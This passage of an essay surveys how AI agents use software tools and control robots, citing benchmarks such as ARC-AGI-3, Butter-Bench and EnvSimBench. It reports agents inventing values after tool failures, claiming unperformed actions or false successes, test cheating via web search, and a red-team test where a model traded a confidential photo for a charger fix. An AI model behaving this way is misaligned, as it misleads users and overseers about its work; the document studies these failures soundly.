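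Both ideas are hard to apply to a software agent because they start from a body that the tool extends or joins. A shell extends the reach of a person at a keyboard, but the agent has no earlier body for it to extend. The harness can also remove the browser between tasks, and the agent will work with whatever tools the new list describes, which counts against treating the shell and browser as the agent's body.

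An agent may have something that works partly like a body model. If it gets a "permission denied" error and then stops planning to write to that folder, it has updated its record of what it can do. But the phrase "my terminal" is little evidence that a model feels ownership, because the model learned from people who write that way about their computers.

### Files and apples

Files are a good example for Ma and Narayanan because people have no better access to them than agents do. A person who opens `report.txt` sees shapes that software draws on a screen, and an agent receives text that software returns. People do have much better access to apples, because they can pick them up and bite them.

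A path such as `invoices/2026-10-14_hosting.pdf` names a file and also gives access to it. An agent that claims the file is empty can check by using the same path in a command. Searching the web for "apple", by contrast, returns text and pictures that people have made, but no apple. The path fits Ma and Narayanan's definition of grounding very well because it has a consistent, causal connection to something outside the agent's words.

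A path identifies a file by its location, much as "the tenant of flat 4" identifies a person by their address. If someone replaces the file, the same path refers to the replacement. An agent can also identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents, but the hash changes if anyone edits a single character. Neither a path nor a hash guarantees that the agent is working with what the user would call the same file.

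The path also names only one file, whereas the word "file" applies to files in general. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, connecting a model to a shell does not change what "file" means when the model uses it, but further training with real files could. That training might reward the model only when it distinguishes an empty file from a missing one, or copying a file from moving it.

An agent's word "apple" could be grounded even if the agent has no access to apples, because the model may be able to borrow the word's reference from people's writing. If reference requires first-hand contact instead, an agent trained on real files could refer to files but not to apples. Giving it cameras and a robot arm on a fruit-sorting line, and rewarding correct sorting during training, could then ground "apple" in the way that using the command line grounds "file".

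Many of the things agents deal with are partly digital. A bank balance is largely defined by the bank's records, so an agent that reads them has nearly direct access to the balance. A shop's stock list, however, may still show twelve apples after someone has stolen one, and the agent can't check the shelf. A debt still exists after an agent deletes the invoice. An agent that treats all of these like files will sometimes be wrong about the world even when every command it ran gave a correct result.

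### Criteria for embodiment

The table applies the main criteria to an agent that works through a shell and a browser and controls no physical device.

| Criterion | Does the agent meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The system and its environment affect each other (Quick and colleagues, in Ziemke) | Yes | It changes files and receives results, but a granite outcrop also qualifies |
| A sustained loop of perception and action (*Noosemia*) | Yes, during a task | The harness keeps returning results until the task ends |
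| Competence gained in the environment where it developed (Riegler) | Sometimes | It depends on whether the model's training included acting through software |
| Spatial presence in the physical world (Ma and Narayanan) | Disputed | The computer has a location, but Ma and Narayanan distinguish the agent from the computer |
| Physical sensors and motors | No | A camera or a robot arm would change this |
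| A body shaped like an organism's (Ziemke) | No | It has no bodily form |
| Postures and expressions that affect social life (Barsalou and colleagues, in Ziemke) | No | It has neither, though it can write to people |
| A sense of owning its body (De Preester and Tsakiris) | No good evidence | It can keep track of its tools without feeling that they are part of it |
| Making and maintaining itself (Maturana and Varela, in Ziemke) | No | People and other machines supply its hardware, parameters and power |
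| Failure from which nobody can restore it (Christov-Moore and colleagues) | Not normally | People can restart it from copies |

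## How much does acting add to what a model can do?

An agent that works only through software can correctly answer questions that the same model would get wrong without tools, even if the agent has no body. Tool use can improve its results in four ways, and a single test score usually combines the effects of several.

Suppose a user asks how much a company spent on couriers in October. The agent can look up the invoices, which contain facts that were not in the model's training text. It can get an exact total by adding the amounts with a short program instead of predicting the digits. If the program crashes because it can't read the comma in "£1,240.00", the agent can use the error message to see what to fix. All of this happens during the task, without changing the model's parameters.

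The remaining gain comes from training. If a developer has trained the model on many tasks like this one and rewarded correct totals, the model may handle the commas before the program crashes. It can still do this when it has no tools and is writing code for someone else to run.

Looking things up helps even the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June, so the model needs a search tool or a user to supply information about anything that happened in July.

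### ReAct and Toolformer

In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM, a Google model, to alternate between written reasoning and actions, such as searching Wikipedia. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, PaLM completed 71 per cent of tasks with the best prompt for reasoning and acting together, compared with 45 per cent when prompted only to act.

Searching was less clearly useful for answering questions. On HotpotQA, where a question may need facts from several articles, the model answered 27.4 per cent of questions correctly with ReAct and 29.4 per cent when it reasoned without searching. Among the failures the researchers examined, invented facts caused 56 per cent of the errors made without search and none of ReAct's, but 23 per cent of ReAct's errors came from searches that returned nothing useful.

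In *Toolformer*, Schick and colleagues (2023) taught a small model when to use tools. They inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the next tokens easier to predict. Then they trained the model on the text with those calls included. On ASDiv, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 7.5 per cent. The trained model scored 14.8 per cent with its tool calls blocked and 40.4 per cent with them allowed. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the calculator during the test, and the rest came from the training.

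### Recent models with and without tools

Companies now publish similar comparisons for much stronger models, often using Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reports DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which scored 42.7 per cent without tools and 60.0 per cent with them.

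The difference is much larger on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. According to *Section 6*, another page of the same summary, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9 per cent with tools, against a baseline of 24.0 per cent.

| Model and test | Without tools | With tools | Conditions with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | Web search, web pages and code, with up to 3 million tokens in total |
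| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7% | 60.0% | Maximum effort; DeepSeek's model card doesn't list the tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview, BrowseComp | 24.0%, also without extended thinking | 86.9% | About 226,000 tokens per task |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between the two models narrowed from 14.1 points without tools to 4.7 with them. Looking things up helps more when a model can recall fewer facts without tools, which may explain part of the change. But each company tested its own model with its own tools, so differences in set-up could also explain some of it.

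These results don't show how much each kind of help contributed. Anthropic's model could search, read web pages and run code, and its harness also summarised the context every 50,000 tokens. A question might need one of these or all of them. In the BrowseComp comparison, the baseline model lacked extended thinking as well as tools, so the difference in scores may not come from tools alone. The baseline still scored 24 per cent, which is surprising on a test of searching and suggests that some of the answers had leaked into the training data (see *Section 6*).

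The number of tokens used for searching depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, used 1.11 million tokens per BrowseComp task and scored 83.7 per cent. Mythos Preview scored slightly higher with about a fifth as many tokens.

Correction by feedback is easier to isolate on puzzles where looking things up doesn't help. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, describes the spread of "refinement loops", which repeatedly improve a program for one puzzle using a feedback signal. For example, a model can write a program for the rule, run it on the example grids, compare the output with the right answers and revise the program. The examples expose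 many wrong rules, but a program that fits all of them can still fail on the test grid.

### The same model in two harnesses

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. The test would not be useful without actions, because a model can find out what the moves do only by making them. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

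In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The model scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

The Standard harness gives the model everything it needs to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long. The table gives ARC Prize's scores at four settings for how much the model reasons, with total costs rounded to the nearest $100:

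| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the harness makes a large difference at both. The gap is 35.9 points at the maximum setting and 45.1 at the high setting, and the better results also cost less.

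OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

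OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that the harness caused a low score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. The better harness added no tools in either case. The model could make the same moves and see the same game, but it kept more of what it had already learned. An agent learns little from trying an action if the harness discards its conclusions before the next move.

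The model also matters a great deal. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score comes from the Standard harness. The fairer comparison, between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, still shows a very large improvement.

Astra also learned from few actions. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, on 96 per cent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and it used 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. The games are a favourable setting, though, because their rules are fixed and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize says the result does not show that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

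### Training on consequences

In all these tests, the model's parameters stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning changes them based on the results of the model's actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent's actions can also earn rewards. Training adjusts the parameters to maximize the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than immediate ones.

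A widely used method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If attempt *i* earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ),

where μ is the average reward of the group, σ is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug, and software runs the project's tests after each attempt. Two attempts pass and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

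If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The method therefore needs tasks that the model can do only some of the time. Li and colleagues see environments as generally better for this than fixed collections of examples, because an environment can supply harder tasks as the model improves.

A developer can also train a model to predict what happens when code runs. Meta trained its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released in 2025, on written traces of running programs and of work in a command line (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026, *False Prophets*). After the line `x = x + 4`, for instance, a trace might record that `x` is now 7. These traces gave the model the record of what code does that was missing from Bender and Koller's Java example. Meta also trained the model with reinforcement learning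 on coding and mathematics, so we can't tell from its overall test scores how much the traces contributed.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, offers a more direct comparison. Agents trained without rewards usually learn by imitating experts, but an expert's record shows only what happened after the expert's choices. Zhang and colleagues had the agent try other actions at the same points and recorded what followed. In one method, they used these records to train the model to predict the state that each action led to. In the other, they had the model use the recorded outcomes to explain why the expert's choice was better, then trained it on the explanations.

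Across eight environments, which included websites and tasks with several tools, both methods generally did better than imitation alone, including on tasks unlike those in training. Neither method needed anyone to score the outcomes. For example, if an agent clicks "Continue" with an empty address field, it can learn from the error message that the page shows.

### Predicting a result and observing it

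Training an agent on the consequences of its actions requires many examples of those consequences. Real environments can be slow, expensive or dangerous to experiment in, so some developers use a language model to simulate the environment by predicting the result of each action. This only works if the predictions are good enough.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could predict the result of a tool call. They gave each model the complete recorded state of a small software environment, the tool call and the tool's code. The model had to predict the message the tool would return and every change to the state. The researchers compared its answer with what happened when they ran the tool. The benchmark has 400 such cases from 167 environments.

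The models predicted the resulting state correctly in 99 to 100 per cent of cases when the call changed nothing, but in only 10 to 23 per cent when it changed something. Turning on reasoning raised the second range to 19 to 25 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes:

| Changes to the state | Correct predictions, worst to best model |
|---|---|
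| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a prediction counts as correct only if every change is right. But accuracy fell more than this rule alone would explain. Gemini got 81 per cent of the single changes right. If it had the same chance of getting each of five changes right, independently of the others, it would get all five right about 35 per cent of the time (0.81⁵), but it did so only 5 per cent of the time. Accuracy probably improved at seven changes because those cases were easier, since Liu and colleagues found that many of the large updates that models got right repeated the same change many times.

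One of their examples shows two different reasons for failure. A tool marks task T-002 as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 mistakenly predicted an error because the task was "already completed", although the state given to the models listed it as in progress. The correct new state also includes the completion time, which the tool reads from the computer's clock to a fraction of a second. No model could work that out from the information it had. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some values exist only when the tool runs, but their expanded test doesn't separate these cases from the others. The scores therefore understate how well the models follow code, though they fairly measure how often a prediction can replace running the tool.

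Wrong predictions can also be hard to notice. When a call made three or more changes and the model predicted the wrong state, four of the models still predicted the message exactly in 50 to 64 per cent of cases. An agent training in such a simulator would then read a normal success message even though the simulator had recorded the wrong state.

Training on real results helped a little. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples of tool calls and their actual effects, none of them from the test environments. The share of states it predicted correctly rose from 29.5 to 45.3 per cent, slightly above the 42.3 per cent achieved by the best of the seven large models without reasoning. The fine-tuned model got 63 more of the 400 answers right, but in 48 of those cases nothing changed, so it mostly learned when to predict no change.

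Some facts about a machine can't be predicted from the command that retrieves them. Imgrund and colleagues gave two models trained to simulate computers, the Code World Model and Qwen-AgentWorld, a command that reports the state of a network interface called `eth0`. Both predicted that the interface was up, but the real test machine had no interface of that name. Qwen-AgentWorld had sensibly guessed from what a typical Linux machine has, but the command contained no information that this machine was different. Across 100 short programs that depended on such outside conditions, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exact output 5 per cent of the time and the Code World Model 11 per cent.

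An agent connected to that machine can list its interfaces with one command. Without that connection, even a larger model with more training would have to guess, as it would about the fan and the lamp in an unfamiliar house.

Prediction is still useful before an action that the agent can't undo. An agent about to delete a folder can't test the result by deleting it, so it has to reason about what will happen, preferably after checking what is in the folder. The best results often come from predicting and observing together. When ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards in one maze game. It also wrote `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize notes that the human testers had no such programs, so this run measures the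 model and its tools together.

### When tools do not help

A tool adds little when the model can already do the task. Searching for the capital of France uses time and tokens and is unlikely to change the answer. It may even do harm if the results are irrelevant or wrong, as some were in ReAct.

Feedback is useful only if it reveals the mistake. Suppose the courier program runs without an error but counts one invoice twice because the folder contains two copies. The agent will report the wrong total. A test that compares the total with the bank statement would catch the mistake, but somebody has to think of that test and give the agent access to the statement. Training has the same weakness if the reward depends only on whether the program runs, because programs with wrong totals are rewarded as much as programs with right ones.

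Tools can also raise a score without making a model better at the task. A model that can search the web may find the answers to a published test. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks web pages known to discuss the test and has a model check the transcripts for answers taken from them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent after a better check found three instances of cheating that the earlier check had missed. The correction is tiny, but it shows that a score with tools depends partly on how well the testers block and detect such sources.

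A tool can't supply information that its environment doesn't contain. If a folder holds only courier invoices, an agent can learn from it exactly what the couriers charged in October, but not whether the parcels arrived.

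## How well do language models control robots and other devices?

Language models' success with language and software has carried over fairly well to robot jobs that mostly involve planning, getting around and recognising things, such as going to the front door to see whether a parcel has arrived. It has carried over less well to picking up the parcel and opening it, because the robot then has to touch things precisely and may not be able to undo its mistakes.

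### Choosing a skill or producing a movement

Developers connect language models to robots in two main ways. In one, the model chooses from a list of skills that engineers have prepared, such as "find a sponge", and separate software moves the motors. In the other, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements themselves, such as how far to shift the gripper.

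SayCan, a Google system, is an early example of choosing from prepared skills. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, point out that a language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the room has none. SayCan therefore gives each skill two scores. The first uses the language model's probabilities to estimate how useful the skill would be as a next step. The second comes from a separate value function, trained by trial and error, which uses the camera image to estimate how likely the robot is to succeed if it tries the skill now. This second score measures an affordance, an action that the situation makes available to the robot. SayCan multiplies the scores, on the assumption that a failed skill makes no progress, and picks the skill with the highest product.

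Suppose the robot is on the other side of the kitchen from a sponge, and the scores are as follows:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model alone would try to pick up a sponge that the robot can't reach, but SayCan chooses "find a sponge". Once the robot reaches the sponge, its chance of picking it up might rise to 0.80, which would make that the best next step. SayCan repeats this process until "done" gets the highest score.

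Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it planned the right steps for 84 per cent of them and the robot completed 74 per cent. In a real office kitchen, planning fell only to 81 per cent, but completion dropped to 60 per cent. The affordance scores helped most when the right plan depended on the current state of the robot and the room. On those 11 instructions, SayCan planned 64 per cent correctly with the scores and 18 per cent without them. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

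Many robots now combine the two designs, using a language model to plan the steps and a VLA to carry them out. Google DeepMind introduced such a pair of models in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). The planner is often small. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) note that the robotics company Figure used a planner with only 7 billion parameters, which reduces delay. They argue that movement was still the bottleneck in jobs like unloading a dishwasher, so a more capable planner would have helped little.

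### Where tools help a robot

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, tested which parts of a robot's work a language model can hand over to other software. They collected more than 100 tools for perceiving, keeping track of a scene, planning and moving, and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and several open models. The table shows the average success rates of the eight models in four simulated environments.

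| Environment | What the agent does | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | Does household chores using ready-made actions, such as picking up an object | 47% | 78% |
| EB-Habitat | Finds and rearranges household objects using ready-made actions | 42% | 56% |
| EB-Navigation | Reaches a named object through small moves and turns | 47% | 83% |
| EB-Manipulation | Controls a robot arm to pick up and place objects | 26% | 33% |

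The gains of 31% on EB-ALFRED and 36% on EB-Navigation in the paper's abstract are percentage points, averaged over the models. As relative improvements, they would be about 65% and 76%.

The gain on EB-Manipulation was only 7 points. A tool can give the model a cup's location, but the gripper still has to reach the cup at the right angle. The models also used the tools poorly. Failing to call a needed tool accounted for 36 per cent of errors in navigation and 45 per cent in manipulation. In the other two environments, the most common error was calling a tool and then ignoring its output.

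Zhou and colleagues also gave the models three jobs on real robots: clearing a desk, using a balance scale and copying a structure made of blocks. Every model failed all ten attempts at every job without tools, but the models succeeded between four and nine times out of ten with them. Because all eight models scored zero without tools, the tools probably supplied something essential to the set-up. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how much each model understood the jobs.

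### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, designed Butter-Bench to make movement easy for the models. The robot resembles a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner. It has no arms, and the model controls it through simple commands to drive, turn, take a photo, go to a point on a map or send a message. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

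| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
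| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the models, at 40 per cent, while people scored 95 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37 per cent, which is only one fewer success in 30 attempts, so the order of the models means little. The gap between the models and people is much too large to be due to chance.

Sharrock and colleagues read the models' reasoning to see what went wrong. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have replied. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly inferred that a bag marked as containing perishables probably held the butter, but it lost track of which way it was facing when it turned for a better view, and gave up. When planning long routes, models often picked points in a straight line towards the target, through walls. Sharrock and colleagues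 attribute even the best score on that task to luck, because failed attempts happened to move the robot round a corner.

Extra training in reasoning about physical tasks didn't fix this. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had that training, scored 27 per cent, well below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, also made movement easy. Their simulated robot picked up an object by bringing its arm close enough, and the model received a written description of the room instead of camera images. The agents completed some of the household tasks, but they also reported successes that hadn't happened and sometimes failed to complete tasks given in sequence, mistakes that better motors and cameras would not have prevented.

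### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how well a model can program an unfamiliar robot. It divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. At that time, Claude couldn't do the work alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

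In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, such as connecting to the robot's camera, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

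Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller managed this with some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next push. The human teams had also failed to write a program that fetched the ball, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

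The tasks that Opus 4.7 did so quickly were mostly software work. The manufacturer's software already made the robot dog walk, and Ilie and colleagues say that the experiment did not test low-level control. The experiment also compared the model with beginners, so it doesn't show that the model is faster than a roboticist.

### GPT-6 Astra moves the arm itself

In September 2026, researchers began testing whether GPT-6 Astra could write the numerical commands that move a robot. The robotics company Galbot found in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that Astra's performance varied widely by task. Astra followed 92 per cent of navigation instructions in one test and found 82 per cent of objects in another, though with long detours. Working with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, it succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts on part of RoboDojo,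 a test of robot arms. It struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand to turn an object.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports much higher scores under more generous conditions. On most of its 12 benchmarks, Astra first studied successful demonstrations of each task and wrote a package of notes, example movements and small programs. The researchers then froze this package and tested the model on new attempts without changing its parameters. They also allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps on all but one benchmark.

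Astra reached 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo and 87.3 per cent on DexJoCo, a test of robot hands. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, studying demonstrations raised its success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent. On RoboDojo, allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled the success rate, because Astra could detect a failed grasp and try again. In one task, it adjusted a demonstrated movement to suit a work surface whose height differed by 4 to 5 centimetres.

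Performance also depends on how the model gives commands. Astra did worse when it specified the angle of every joint than when it specified where the gripper should go and left the joints to other software. It did better when it reviewed and corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed, but each review used more tokens.

These scores show that general reasoning skill can help with detailed movement, which was much less clear from SayCan or Project Fetch. They also depend on conditions that are easier to provide in simulation. On eight real robot set-ups, demonstrations were expensive to collect, and the researchers could no longer give Astra ten times as many steps to recover from mistakes. It handled simple grasping on a table well but had trouble with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks.

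### Why the physical world is harder

An agent can easily fix and rerun a faulty program many times, but a robot has fewer chances to try again.

Delay is usually a bigger problem when a model controls a robot than when it edits a file, because physical objects can move while the model thinks. If a model takes four seconds to choose each command, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels two metres before the next command arrives. In a prototype test, the simulated world kept running while Astra reasoned, so Astra's observations could be out of date by the time it acted. Developers reduce the problem by leaving fast corrections to other software. On a real humanoid robot, for example, a separate high-frequency controller handled walking while Astra decided what to do.

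Camera images are noisier than the output of software commands. A command that lists a folder returns exact names, but an image may contain glare, shadows or partly hidden objects. In the Butter-Bench trials, models often failed to tell stairs from ramps. Astra sometimes moved its camera to get a better view, which helps but takes more time.

Repeated attempts run down a robot's batteries, strain its motors and damage whatever it is holding. Failed attempts don't wear out a program, but a gripper that keeps hitting a table may no longer close properly. The model then has to control a robot that differs from the one in its demonstrations.

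A robot cannot undo some mistakes, such as breaking an egg, the way a programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* lists irreversible failures among the model's main remaining limitations. Giving the model more steps helps only if the task can still be completed.

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a February report for the research institute Epoch AI, found that autonomous robots deliver food and inspect remote sites commercially, while most jobs that involve handling objects remain in the laboratory. They point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. Warehouse robots pick up varied items with more than 99 per cent reliability, partly because companies can design the warehouse around them, whereas homes vary much more. One company's robots folded T-shirts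 and shorts successfully 95 per cent of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75 per cent of the time.

Newer models let robots attempt a wider range of tasks. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a VLA that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingers and can tie knots or seal a plastic bag. A version that runs on the robot, without an internet connection, can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of training, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Parada acknowledges that the humanoids still need to move faster. The news site gmagazine reports success rates of 32 to 92 per cent for work with multi-fingered hands. Google DeepMind (2026) warns in the on-device model's card that the model has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those in its training or to control robots with many joints.

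Home devices and phones avoid many of these problems because switching on a smart lamp or tapping an icon takes little physical skill. Reading an instrument is harder if it has a dial and no data connection. According to devtake's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is the brain, not the hands*, the April 2026 version of Google's reasoning model read industrial gauges and similar instruments correctly 86 per cent of the time in Google's own test, compared with 23 per cent for its predecessor. With a feature for examining images more closely, it reached 93 per cent. That accuracy would be useful for a robot on an inspection round, but a 7 per cent error rate would be too high for an agent that opens valves without anyone checking.

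### Tests of physical safety

Some accidents happen because the model lacks information about what its robot can do. In the Butter-Bench trials, models tried to drive the wheeled robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Even then, on at least one occasion, a model identified the danger and moved closer to photograph the stairs as a warning, then drove over the edge because it controlled the robot poorly. Sharrock and colleagues add that nobody could list every limitation of a more complicated robot.

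The researchers also tested whether pressure could lead a model to misuse the robot. They let the battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, but it had described the screen as an email inbox and may not have realised the document was confidential. The result is therefore weak evidence that the pressure made any difference.

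Google's recent tests focus on the model that supervises a robot's movements. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind released with Gemini Robotics 2, measures whether this model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that Google's new reasoning model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume work only when the area was clear. Google also says the model did better than other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

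These tests cover decisions that a robot in a home would constantly have to make, but Google ran them on its own model. Stopping for a person also requires the person to be visible to the camera and the command to arrive in time. Google DeepMind combines the model's checks with traditional physical safety measures. For example, an emergency stop that cuts the power still works when the model misclassifies a staircase as a ramp.

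## Do agents know the true state of what they act on?

A software agent receives exact text where a robot receives a noisy camera image, but it can still be wrong about its surroundings. The main errors could all occur while an agent handles a folder of invoices:

| Error | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Inventing a result | A lookup fails, and the agent reports a total of £1,240 anyway |
| Claiming an action it did not take | The agent says that it archived the invoices but never called `move_files` |
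| Missing a silent failure | The login has expired, so the tool returns an empty list marked "ok", and the agent concludes that there are no invoices |
| Relying on an outdated observation | A colleague adds an invoice after the agent has listed the folder, and the agent sends out the old total |
| Mistaking a real system for a simulated one | The agent takes the folder for test data and deletes the firm's only records |

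One error often leads to another. If the agent misses a silent failure, it may invent the missing figure and then tell the user it has paid the bill. Its report is also harder to doubt than a chat-only model's guess, because the user knows the agent could have checked.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun, Min and colleagues pointed out that most research on tool use treated choosing the right tool as the main difficulty. They studied what happens when the right tool gives a wrong answer without an error message, as a faulty calculator might. According to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), models often accepted the wrong output, though a short warning in the prompt helped them notice it. In later experiments with other faults, agents had the most trouble with silent failures. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, counts outdated data among silent errors.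 Last week's price, for example, has the right form and triggers no error message.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model tells the user after a tool fails. Each of its 1,024 questions asks for an exact value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance or a patient's blood test result. The model has to call a tool, but the tool never returns a usable answer. Sometimes it reports an error, but in most cases it returns the status "ok" with a value that is missing, garbled or out of date.

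The researchers counted a response as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's reply couldn't support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as a policy that doesn't exist. On the 688 questions that the tool was supposed to be able to answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest 14.1 per cent of the time. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
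|---|---|
| A server error or timeout, reported as an error | 0% |
| "ok", with the reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "ok", with outdated or unavailable information | 18.6% |
| "ok", with garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The model reported the problem every time an explicit message about it appeared in the tool's output, but it was dishonest in about 19 per cent of the cases where it had to infer that something had gone wrong.

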